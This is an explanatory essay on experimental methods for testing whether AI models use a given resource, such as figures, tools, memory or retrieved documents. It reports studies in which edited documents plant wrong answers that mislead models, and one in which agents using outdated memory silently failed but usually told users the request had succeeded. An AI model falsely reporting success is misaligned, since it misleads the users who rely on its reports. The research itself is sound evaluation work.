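Suppose a hospital further trains a model on its X-rays, and the model's accuracy rises. Withholding the X-rays from the finished model tests whether its answers depend on them. It doesn't test whether the model improved by learning from them, because the training may have taught it something else, such as how to word a diagnosis. To find out, the hospital needs to put a second model through the same training without X-rays and then test it with them.

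### Learning geometry without the figures

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran both comparisons in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. They trained one version on 1,288 geometry problems with figures and another on the text alone, then tested both on 601 other problems, with and without figures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

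| | Tested with figures | Tested without figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5 | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| Trained with figures | 41.3 | 10.4 | 30.9 |
| Trained without figures | 31.2 | 11.2 | 20.0 |

When the test included figures, training with figures raised accuracy by 23.8 points and training without them raised it by 13.7. When the test had no figures, the gains were only 3.6 and 4.4 points, respectively.

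The gap in each row shows how much a model depends on the figures when it answers. It nearly tripled in the model that trained with figures, but it also nearly doubled in the model that saw none during this training. The wider gap alone therefore doesn't show that the first model learned to read figures by training with them. The first column is a better guide to what that model learned from the figures. The two trained models differ there by 10.1 points, less than half of the 23.8-point improvement.

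In the early baselines for visual question answering, the blind model lacked the image in both training and the test. The same comparison here would be between 41.3 and 11.2 percent. The difference of 30.1 points combines 10.1 points from having figures in training with 20.0 from having them in the test.

A model trained on geometry problems without their figures could improve and still need the figures in the test. The figure supplies lengths and angles, and the model has to reason from them. Practice on the text alone could improve that reasoning, but the improvement would show only when a figure supplies the numbers. Such practice could also teach the model to state its answers in a form that the scoring program can read. To check whether format explained the gain, Ye and colleagues set aside the 104 questions on which the untrained model had given no readable answer. On the other 497,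 training without figures still produced 54 percent of the gain from training with them, so format isn't the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random or wrong, which suggests that this kind of training partly brings out skills a model already has.

In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, training with a grey rectangle in place of each figure produced 78 percent of the gain from real figures. The 95 percent interval runs from 64 to 92 percent, but it doesn't include variation between training runs, since there was only one run of each kind.

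Separate tests measured which visual skills had changed in the small model. One asked for the value at a marked place on a plot, and the model had to answer correctly for both of two plots that differed in one fact. Scores rose by 14.3 points after training with figures and by 13.8 after training with grey rectangles. Another test named a point and left the model to find it. Scores on that test rose by 1.8 points after training with figures and fell by 2.8 after training with grey rectangles. Training on real figures barely improved the model's ability to find things in a picture, although its geometry score more than doubled.

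### Tasks that require looking

Ye and colleagues then built a task on which blind training fails. Each image is a plot of labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. The text gives no clue to which point that is. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20. Its accuracy rose from 42.5 to 74.0 percent after 30 steps of training, and to 87.5 percent after 100. A copy trained for 30 steps on grey rectangles scored 38.5 percent, slightly worse than before training. Over four pairs of runs, the advantage of training on real plots averaged 35.4 percentage points.

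The blind copy had very little to learn from, however. The training method compares five answers to each question, so correctness can guide it only when some of the five are right and others wrong. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance of such a mixture is

$$1 - p^5 - (1 - p)^5.$$

On the geometry test, the untrained small model was right 9 percent of the time with a grey rectangle. If every question had that success rate, 38 percent of the groups of five answers would contain both right and wrong ones. On the plots, the untrained larger model was right 0.3 percent of the time without images, so under the same assumption only 1.5 percent of the groups would contain both. The blind copy may therefore have failed because it almost never produced a right answer for the training to reward.

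A third version of the training helps show what the images contributed. It kept the plots but added a written description of each one, from which the model could often read off the answer. The model earned nearly full marks for correctness during this training, but when tested with the image alone, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 after training on the plots without descriptions. Despite the frequent rewards, it learned much less about finding points on a plot than when it had to look for them.

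Training with real images also does not guarantee that visual skill will improve. In two longer training runs of the small model on geometry with figures, accuracy rose from 17.5 percent to 43.6 and 45.3 percent, while its score for finding named points on plots fell from 45.5 percent to 40.7 and 41.3 percent. The cause of the decline is unclear because these runs also trained the part of the network that processes images and used different data and rewards from the shorter runs.

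### Learning to crop and zoom

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that lets a model crop and enlarge part of an image. They trained Qwen3-VL, which had used this tool in its earlier training, and Qwen2.5-VL, which had not. The training used about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, and rewarded only correct final answers. At regular points during this training, the researchers tested each model on six benchmarks with and without the tool.

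Let $A_{\text{with}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{without}}(t)$ be the two accuracies after $t$ steps, and let $G(t)$ be the gap, so that $A_{\text{with}}(t) = A_{\text{without}}(t) + G(t)$. Subtracting the same equation at the start of training gives

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{with}}(t) - A_{\text{with}}(0)}_{\text{total improvement}} = \underbrace{A_{\text{without}}(t) - A_{\text{without}}(0)}_{\text{tool-free change}} + \underbrace{G(t) - G(0)}_{\text{change in the gap}}.$$

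The accuracies at the start and end of training show how this works (percent correct, averaged over the benchmarks).

| Model | Condition | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | With the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 | +23.4 |
| | Without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | +15.0 |
| | Gap | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | With the tool | 61.2 | 74.2 | +13.0 |
| | Without the tool | 53.0 | 69.3 | +16.3 |
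| | Gap | +8.2 | +4.9 | −3.3 |

Some figures differ by 0.1 from what the table implies because of rounding, and other tables in the study give slightly different accuracies for the same models. Most of each model's improvement also appeared without the tool. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it, so the gap between the two scores shrank.

To summarise the whole course of training, Ma and colleagues add up the size of each change over all the test points, ignoring its sign:

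$$\text{tool share} = \frac{\int |G(t) - G(0)|\,dt}{\int |A_{\text{without}}(t) - A_{\text{without}}(0)|\,dt + \int |G(t) - G(0)|\,dt}$$

The tool share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. The formula counts a shrinking gap the same way as a growing one, and Qwen3-VL's gap was shrinking, so its share of 0.22 does not mean that 22 percent of its improvement came from the tool.

### Gains and losses, with and without a call

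A log of the tool calls divides both gains and losses in two. Gains come from $F$, the questions that the model gets wrong without the tool, and losses come from $S$, those it gets right. In each group, the model either calls the tool ($c$) or doesn't ($\bar{c}$), so the gap has four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
G ={} & P(F)\,P(c \mid F)\,P(\text{right} \mid c, F) && \text{gains with a call} \\
&+ P(F)\,P(\bar{c} \mid F)\,P(\text{right} \mid \bar{c}, F) && \text{gains without a call} \\
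&- P(S)\,P(c \mid S)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid c, S) && \text{losses with a call} \\
&- P(S)\,P(\bar{c} \mid S)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid \bar{c}, S) && \text{losses without a call}
\end{aligned}$$

The answer can change without a call because the tool's description is in the prompt. Each term is the product of three factors: the share of questions in the group, how often the model calls the tool on them (or doesn't), and how often the outcome then changes. Suppose a model fails 50 of 100 questions without the tool, calls the tool on 20 of those and gets 2 of the 20 right. Its gains with a call are 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 points. If that figure falls during training, the model may be using the tool less well, calling it less often, or failing fewer questions without it.

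Training mostly reduced the harm from calling the tool. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on questions it could answer without it, it got 40 percent of them wrong before training and 4 percent afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 16 to 7 percent. On questions the models got wrong without the tool, their success rate with it changed much less, from 10 to 13 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and from 41 to 37 percent for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to coexist with the tool but not to master it.

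The questions in each group changed during training. As a model improves, it stops failing the easier questions, so a steady success rate on the remaining failures could hide real progress. The researchers therefore followed the questions that each model had failed at the start. The tool's success on these rose substantially, but it barely rose on those that the model still couldn't answer without the tool. They also examined Qwen2.5-VL's most persistent failures by hand. In a sample of 100 failures where the model hadn't called the tool, they judged that it should have called it in 82. In 99 failures where it had called the tool, it cropped the wrong area in 52, and found the right area but still answered wrongly in 37.

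Fewer losses still help users, since preventing the tool from causing a wrong answer is worth as much as using it to correct one. The study gives good evidence that training taught these two models little about extracting new information from crops, but it tested no other tools.

### Training without the tool

Ma and colleagues also gave both models the same amount of training without the tool. Tool-free accuracy was then 64.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 63.6 percent after training with the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8 and 68.1 percent. Access to the tool during training therefore made little difference to the models' accuracy without it. Ma and colleagues take this as support for using tool-free accuracy to measure the part of the improvement that doesn't depend on the tool.

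After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL almost stopped calling it even when the tool was available, so both its gains and its losses from calls fell to nearly zero. It needed practice with the tool to keep using it. Qwen3-VL changed in much the same way whether or not it had the tool in training, and its losses from calls fell in both cases. Practice with the tool is therefore probably not the main reason those losses fell.

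The researchers also tried a small bonus for correct answers that included a call. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often and had more gains from calls, but more losses too.

### The cost of a tool's description

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL did worse with the tool than without it. One possible reason is that the tool's description distracted the model. To measure the effect of the description alone, Ma and colleagues gave the untrained models prompts that included it, but did not let them run the tool, and recorded the percentage of correct answers.

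| Model | No tool | Description only | Tool available | Gap from no tool | Gap from description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 | +8.2 | +21.2 |

The conclusion about each model depends on the baseline. Qwen2.5-VL scores about 6 points lower with access to the tool than with no tool, but running the tool makes almost no difference compared with having the description alone. For Qwen3-VL, the benefit is 8 points with one baseline and 21 with the other.

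Ma and colleagues chose the tool-free baseline because showing a model a tool and then forbidding its use is artificial. Much of the 21-point gap would then come from removing a handicap that the experimenters had imposed. This is a good reason, especially for Qwen3-VL, which had learned to use this tool. Its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 82.7 to 57.1 percent when it could see the tool's description but not run the tool, perhaps because it kept trying to call the tool. The tool-free baseline also matches the decision a developer faces, since nobody would install the description alone.

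The description-only arm still helps in interpreting the training results, because it shows that the description alone lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 5.8 points before training. The model's gap rose by 8.4 points during training, and much of that rise could have come from the model learning to ignore the description. The four terms also support this explanation, because the losses that fell most in this model were those where it made no call.

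### Extra input as noise in training

This problem appeared earlier in translation research. Around 2019, many systems had a second *encoder*, a part of the network that processes the preceding sentence, and scored higher than systems given one sentence at a time. Kim, Tran and Ney investigated why in *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?* (2019). In their tests, adding the preceding sentence raised the BLEU score from 31.4 to 32.5 for English to Italian and from 28.9 to 30.3 for English to German. Native speakers then read all 1,625 translations that had improved by an automatic measure. They could trace the improvement, such as a better pronoun or a word that fitted the topic, to the context in only 7.5 percent of them.

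Kim and colleagues suspected that the extra input mainly acted as *regularisation*, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A standard form is *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With stronger dropout, the systems without context scored slightly higher than those with it (33.7 against 33.5 for Italian, and 32.3 against 32.0 for German). The advantage of context also disappeared in a German system trained on much more data.

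Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, tested the idea by training systems whose second encoder received either the preceding sentence or useless context, which was a string of random words or the same fixed sentence every time. The English-to-German BLEU scores for one design were as follows.

| Input to the second encoder in training | Same kind of input in the test | Second encoder off in the test |
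|---|---|---|
| Preceding sentence | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| Random words | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Fixed sentence | 31.1 | 31.1 |

A system without a second encoder scored 30.2. Useless context therefore helped at least as much as real context, and the benefit remained when the second encoder was turned off. Adding random numbers inside an ordinary system during training had a similar effect (30.9). The differences are small, but useless context matched real context in the other three language pairs too. Noise may not fully explain the gain, since a fixed sentence isn't random. The systems with a second encoder also had a second stage of training, which could account for some of the gain.

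In the geometry study, much of the improvement required figures in the test but not in training, whereas the translation systems needed an extra input only in training. Someone who only switched off the second encoder in a finished translation system would find no loss and might wrongly conclude that the encoder had never been useful. If they instead only compared systems trained with and without the encoder, they might wrongly conclude that the systems trained with it had learned to use the preceding sentence. CXMI avoids this latter mistake because it compares one model with itself.

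Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Context Encoding*, questioned the noise explanation because BLEU may miss the few words for which context matters. They tested whether systems chose the right German pronoun when given the real preceding sentences. A system trained with real context and one trained with random sentences were each right 46 percent of the time. Appicharla and colleagues conclude that even random context can teach a system to use information from other sentences. A simpler explanation is that neither system made much use of the context. When the noun that determined the pronoun was in another sentence, the systems were right only 39 and 40 percent of the time, not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing among three pronouns.

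The content of a resource can also have a lasting benefit. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text, in the same order. One model in each pair saw the images that went with some of the text, and the other received empty padding of the same length. The images made almost no difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text. But for much of its training, the largest model trained with images did better than its counterpart on text-only spatial problems about locating things, navigating and planning. Its advantage was less consistent in geometry and everyday physics. Because the padding was as long as the images, longer input can't explain these results, though differences between training runs might explain some of them.

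### Retraining after removal

Removing a resource only at test time gives a trained model inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) instead proposed training a new model on inputs with the same parts removed. They wanted to evaluate methods that identify which pixels matter most to an image classifier. If a method is good, removing the pixels it picks should lower the new model's accuracy more than removing random pixels.

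In one experiment, a classifier that scored 76.7 percent on intact photographs scored 0.5 percent after a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with an average colour. New classifiers trained on the altered photographs scored 63.5 percent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the objects. The first classifier's score therefore fell mainly because the altered photographs were unlike any it had trained on.

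The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that retraining reveals more about which features are important in the dataset than about the particular model under study. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Accuracy can also hold up when the original model relied entirely on the removed pixels, because the new model can learn from other pixels that show the same thing. The text-only model that beat radiologists on X-ray questions is likewise weak evidence about how other models reach their answers.

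Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that a method can score well on this test without revealing more about the model. New classifiers trained on photographs of birds reached 71.0 percent accuracy when a random half of the pixels were removed, but only 28.2 percent when a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Neither choice of pixels depended on any model, but the rectangle hid whole parts of the bird, while removing scattered pixels left some of every part visible. Methods that pick out solid patches therefore tend to score better. When Song and colleagues blurred the maps of important pixels from various methods, the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring a map can't add information about the model.

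## Changing the resource's content instead of removing it

Suppose a company's travel policy limits hotels in Oslo to 1,800 kroner a night. In a content swap, an experimenter changes the figure to 2,300 and asks the agent for the limit. If the agent reads the policy, it should answer 2,300. An agent that ignores the file, or is merely confused by the edit, would be unlikely to give that figure. The swap lets the experimenter predict a specific new answer, whereas removing the file lets them predict only a lower score.

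Let $c$ be the original content, $c'$ the edited content and $a'$ the answer that the edited content supports. A simple measure is

$$\text{follow rate} = P(a' \mid c') - P(a' \mid c).$$

The second term subtracts the cases where the model would have given that answer anyway. If the agent outputs 2,300 in 90 of 100 runs with the edited policy and in none with the original, the follow rate is 0.90.

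The two versions of the policy file have the same length and format, and the agent gets the same instructions with each. A difference in length, format, instructions or whether the agent has a file therefore can't explain the result, as it could if the file were removed.

But the swapped-in content may contradict what the model learned in training, or be so implausible that the model disregards it. The edit may also leave some of the old content in place, for instance if the policy repeats the Oslo limit in an appendix that the experimenter overlooked.

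### Documents that contradict the model's memory

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen language models and search agents in *RAG-Stress* (a different test from RAGStress) by swapping a correct answer for a wrong one in a document. They first asked each model trivia questions without documents and kept the questions it answered correctly. They then edited one statement in a supporting passage to name a chosen wrong answer of the same type, such as the game series *Uncharted* in place of *Tomb Raider*. They counted a response as misled only if it gave that wrong answer.

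When instructed to trust the documents even if they looked mistaken, GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer to about 20 percent of the questions. When allowed to prefer its own knowledge, it gave the planted answer to about 8 percent. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 34 to 43 percent under the first instruction, depending on where the edited statement appeared in the passage. With unedited passages, the documents mostly agreed with the models' own knowledge, so average accuracy was nearly the same under both instructions and did not show the difference in reliance.

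A model with a low rate may still have read the passage and rejected the false statement in it. *ClashEval* (2024), an older test, found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus each gave the document's answer about 90 percent of the time when only the document was right. When only the model's own earlier answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's wrong answer 61 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31 percent. Claude Opus could evidently take answers from documents as well as GPT-4o could, but it rejected wrong ones more often.

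A model is more likely to resist changed content when it knows the subject well. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) scored how well models of 8 to 13 billion parameters could answer each question without retrieved text. The models replaced their own answer with the retrieved one about 42 percent of the time on questions they could hardly answer, but only 4 percent of the time on questions they could answer well. An experimenter who changed only well-known facts could mistake a model's confidence in its own answer for a failure to read the resource.

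Implausible content has a similar effect. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) established what a model believed and then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

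In one task, the prompt told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2 percent with agreeing passages, 33.7 percent with plausible contradictions and 71.8 percent with absurd ones. The plausible contradictions clearly influenced the model despite the instruction, but a test using only absurd ones would have shown less than a third of that effect. When the prompt instead told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, its accuracy was still about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones.

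The hotel limit avoids both problems, because the model learned nothing about it in training and either figure is believable. Private or invented facts like this give the clearest test of whether a model can read a resource. They don't show how the model would weigh the same resource against something it learned in training.

### Agents' records and summaries of past tasks

Some agents store their experience as text and consult it on later tasks, while the model itself stays the same. They may keep raw, step-by-step records of the observations and actions in an earlier attempt, or condensed summaries of general lessons from many attempts. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited both kinds of memory in four agent systems, using 13 language models and nine sets of tasks. The tasks included answering questions, solving math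 problems, using websites and doing household chores in a simulator.

| Edit | To raw records | To summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Delete the text but keep the heading | The same |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Irrelevant | Substitute records of unrelated tasks | Substitute general remarks, for example about art and literature |
| Corrupt | Not used | Replace some words with error marks |
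| Filler | Not used | Replace the text with symbols |

The contrast was sharpest when teams of agents with a shared memory did the household chores. The memory held summaries and two kinds of raw records: curated reference examples and the agents' own past attempts. The table gives the percentage of the 134 chores completed.

| Model | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Irrelevant reference examples | 78.4 | 47.8 |
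| Qwen3-235B | Agents' own records emptied | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Summaries replaced with symbols | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Agents' own records shuffled | 75.4 | 47.0 |

GPT-5.2 completed only one fewer chore when the summaries were replaced with symbols, but 41 fewer when it was given irrelevant examples. Shuffling the steps is especially informative because it keeps nearly every word of the records. GPT-5.2 must have depended on the order of the steps, either because the right order helped it or because the wrong order misled it.

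Most of the other tests showed the same pattern, though some were too small to rule out a moderate effect of the summaries. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 percent with intact memory and 47 to 56 percent with edited summaries, and each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

One of the four systems stores only summaries, so its agent could not have relied on raw records instead. Deleting the summaries lowered its success on all four types of web task, but replacing them with corrupted summaries, irrelevant remarks or symbols did little harm. These replacements suggest that much of the benefit came from having some text in that place, whereas deletion alone would have suggested that the agent used the summaries' content. Nobody has explained why symbols should help an agent use a website.

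Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents often disregard or misinterpret condensed experience. But the summaries may instead have contained little worth using. One told the agent to refine its search query when a search kept returning unrelated results, which a capable model would do anyway. If the model doesn't need the advice, changing it should not affect the model's success, even if it reads every word. The corrupted version of this summary also differed little from the original, since a few error marks left most of the advice readable.

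Zhao and colleagues accept that models ignore changes to summaries partly because the summaries are vague, but they doubt that vagueness is the only cause. In one system, each model wrote its own summaries, and larger models ignored changes to them as much as smaller ones did, even though larger models should write better summaries. But larger models also need general advice less, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

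The effect of editing memory also depends on the task. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, even editing the raw records had little effect on Qwen3-32B. On one set, it scored 62 percent with intact memory and 63 to 65 percent with the edited records. The form of the memory can't explain that result. The model could probably already answer such questions without the records.

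Some agents clearly followed a summary. In one case, a shopper asked about the refund for a cancelled order. The agent's memory included advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice, skipped the details and reported $2,126.32. Without the summaries, it opened the right order and found the correct total of $365.42. Zhao and colleagues found many failures like this, in which summaries distracted agents or encouraged false assumptions. An average success rate can hide these failures if the summaries help on other tasks, so a better test would change a specific instruction in a summary and check whether the agent follows the new one.

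### Out-of-date experience

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) created such a test by changing the tools instead of the memory. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. An agent completed a task with one version, then a similar task with either the same version or the other. In both cases the agent's experience was its own and had been correct at the time. A third group of agents had no earlier task.

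The services accepted outdated requests without returning an error. An agent that wrote "attendees" in the newer calendar created an event with no participants, and usually told the user that the request had succeeded.

In one experiment, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest. The six models succeeded in 63 percent of tasks with no experience, 100 percent with valid experience and 23 percent with out-of-date experience. Out-of-date experience therefore lowered success by 40 percentage points compared with no experience, which is evidence that the models used it. Every agent with out-of-date experience used the old meaning in its first attempt to store the data. A general preference for one convention can't explain this, because the researchers ran each change in both directions. Confusion can't explain it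 either, because it would not have produced the old meaning every time.

Since every first attempt was wrong, the 23 percent that succeeded must have corrected themselves afterwards. Measuring final success therefore underestimates how much the agents relied on their experience, and their first action is a better measure.

In another experiment, agents needed information from the earlier task to complete the later one. For example, a user might introduce two people as "my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the panel. Agents without the earlier task succeeded 3 to 10 percent of the time. Those with out-of-date experience put the right content, such as the right participants, into their first attempt in 95 to 100 percent of runs, so nearly all of them had used the memory. But many also copied the outdated field or value. Compared with valid experience, this lowered success by 53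 percentage points when the earlier conversation was still in the prompt, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had only notes or a saved script from the earlier task.

Agents do act on condensed experience, such as notes, when it contains a specific fact that the task requires. The smaller loss with notes fits the contrast that Zhao and colleagues found between records and summaries, but there are simpler explanations. Only 60 to 73 percent of the memory files contained the outdated detail, and agents with notes consulted the documentation more often.

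In one condition of the study, the researchers also wrote the earlier task's history themselves and either included or omitted a single step, in which the agent checks the stored result. The agents copied the procedure as well as the field names. Among agents with out-of-date experience, 84 percent checked their own result in the later task when the history included the check, compared with 17 percent when it did not.

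These results cover 12,624 runs, but the services were small and artificial, and each changed in only one way.

### Erasing one technique

An experimenter can delete one piece of knowledge from an agent's memory and leave the rest. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues did this in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) with agents that had spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned goal. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. They could move around and pick up, stack and throw objects, and they recorded what they learned in text files. Most of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks.

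The researchers erased every mention of this technique from Agent 2's files. They then gave the edited and unedited versions four goals, with five one-hour runs for each. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The average number of towers fell from six to two, while scores on the other three goals did not change significantly. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, so the agent did about as well as it could without the technique.

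If all four scores had fallen, the edit might simply have damaged the files or made the agent more cautious, but such general causes are unlikely to affect only one of the four goals. The drop also occurred where we would expect it from the deleted text, and the score fell only as far as the number of towers that the original blocks allow. The rest of the memory acts as a kind of control because the agent could still use it for the other goals.

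Deleting memories from two other agents also had specific effects. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that it should build towers by throwing blocks because placing them was unreliable. It built taller towers once the note was deleted. Agent 1 had learned to jump before throwing, which sends a block higher. Without that memory, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. The same deletion helped it get more objects up there in a separate task, perhaps because it went back to carrying them.

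This evidence is limited because each version was run only five times. The statistical test can detect a difference only when the two sets of scores barely overlap, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline on the other three goals. The researchers also chose which three agents to edit. Deleting both techniques from the same agent, one at a time, would be more convincing, especially if the results were also compared with those from deleting an irrelevant passage of the same length.

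Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, apply the same reasoning to single answers about sound. They mixed recordings of everyday noises and asked eight audio models whether a particular sound was present. They then deleted each sound in turn and measured how far the model's score for "present" over "absent" fell. If $\Delta_t$ is the fall from deleting the sound in question and $\Delta_j$ the fall from deleting another sound $j$, the test is whether

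$$H = \Delta_t - \max\big(0, \max_j \Delta_j\big)$$

is greater than zero. This requires the target's removal to lower the score, and to lower it more than the removal of any other sound.

In one mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni-30B correctly reported a creak. Deleting the creak lowered the score by 0.75, but deleting the footsteps lowered it by 2.75, so $H$ is −2. The first drop alone would have looked like evidence that the model had heard the creak. Across 18,911 correct answers, 6.3 percent failed the test, and a check that deleted only the target would have missed 42.5 percent of those failures. Failures became more common as the other sounds grew louder relative to the target, even after the researchers restored each edited clip to its original loudness. Passing shows only that the scores were in the right order for that mixture.

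### The same words in a different voice

Swapping a resource's content can also isolate the effect of one property. Developers of voice assistants use audio-language models as judges, assuming that a judge that can hear the audio pays attention to the speaker's tone. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests this assumption with 189 sentences, each spoken in two contrasting emotions. Each judge heard one recording and chose between two replies, one suited to each emotion.

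A judge that relies only on the words makes the same choice both times, so its accuracy is 50 percent no matter how well it processes the text. The balanced image pairs in visual question answering work the same way.

When judges were prompted to attend to emotion and tone, Gemini-3-Pro chose correctly 65.3 percent of the time, and non-Gemini judges scored between 47 and 60 percent. When Gemini-3-Pro was given both recordings and had to match them to the two replies, it scored 91.0 percent. It could evidently distinguish the recordings, but often failed to use the difference when judging a single recording, which is how developers normally use such judges.

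A judge may fail because it doesn't recognise the emotion, doesn't know which reply suits that emotion, or doesn't combine the two. Miller and colleagues therefore asked each judge to name the emotion and, separately, to choose a reply after reading a description of the emotion. Gemini-3-Pro passed both tests but still chose the wrong reply from the audio on 19 percent of items. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

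Five human listeners scored between 62 and 100 percent on these items, so Gemini-3-Pro did about as well as the lowest-scoring listener. In longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user became frustrated, listeners scored 88 to 92 percent, while every judge was close to chance on single recordings. Most of the voices were synthetic, but real speech gave a similar pattern on the single sentences.

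An audio judge can also respond to the wrong property of a voice. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that six speech judges consistently preferred louder audio. If an edit changes both loudness and tone, either could have changed the verdict. A changed verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge used the relevant part of the recording, unless the verdict changed in the direction that part predicts.

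### Reasoning that a model writes for itself

A model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, becomes part of the input for the final answer, so researchers can edit it like any other resource. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. They cut the reasoning off after the first third, replaced every character with a dot, replaced one word with its opposite, or rewrote most of the text. After each edit, they measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell.

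On questions that mainly test knowledge, the one-word mistake lowered the answer's probability in 4 percent of cases in English and 35 percent in Yoruba, a language with far less training text. These figures include relative falls as small as about 1 percent, which is a low threshold, but the mistake also changed the answer itself more often in Yoruba. Among knowledge questions that a model answered in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. On mathematics and logic questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

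The researchers suggest that models rely more on their written reasoning when they can't recall the answer, which would explain why the contrast is greater on knowledge questions. Models similarly follow documents more readily on unfamiliar subjects. The suggestion also means an unchanged answer in English doesn't show that the reasoning played no part, since the model may have known the answer anyway.

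The editing model changed a single word, as instructed, in only 67 percent of the English texts and about half of those in Bengali and Swahili. When the researchers kept only the single-word edits, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The rewriting was supposed to preserve the meaning, but it changed answers twice as often as the deliberate mistakes did, so the researchers treated it as another form of damage. The models produced usable reasoning and answers for 97 percent of the English questions but only 35 percent of the Yoruba ones, and the usable cases may not be typical.

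If a model uses its written reasoning, replacing a word in that reasoning with its opposite should make the original answer less likely, but this doesn't predict which answer the model will give instead. Rewriting the reasoning to support a chosen wrong option would be a stronger test, because it predicts a specific answer. Even if the model gave that answer, its written reasoning might still be incomplete, because reasoning can determine an answer without mentioning everything that influenced the reasoning.

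### Words that reappear in the output

Looking for the resource's words in the model's output does not replace the experiment. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, measured such matches for coding agents that received information about earlier bug fixes. They counted how many of the file and function names in that information also appeared in the agent's own text or commands, excluding names the agent had used in a run without the information. They state that such matches establish "presence rather than causal use".

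In one of their results, agents that received a summary of the most relevant earlier fix repeated 45.7 percent of its names, compared with 3.4 percent for an unrelated summary. Yet they fixed 23 of 99 bugs, the same number as agents with no memory in the matching run, though they used fewer tokens. The summary may have reduced token use without helping the agents fix more bugs, but neither the repeated names nor the equal number of fixes can show whether it did.

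A name can reappear for other reasons. An agent fixing a bug in a program's date functions will probably open the file that contains them, whether or not a summary mentions it. Excluding names that also appear in one run without the summary removes some of these coincidences, but another such run might take a different path and use other names. An agent may also mention a file only to say that it is irrelevant. In four of the test conditions, agents that repeated a larger share of the names fixed slightly more bugs, but this could be because the right files were easier to find when the bug was simple. The relationship disappeared when all the agents received the structured notes the researchers designed.

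An agent may also use a resource without repeating its words. If a summary warns against editing a certain file, an agent that obeys may never mention the file. The experimenter can test for this influence with a swap, by changing the warning to name a different file and checking whether the agent now avoids that file and edits the first.
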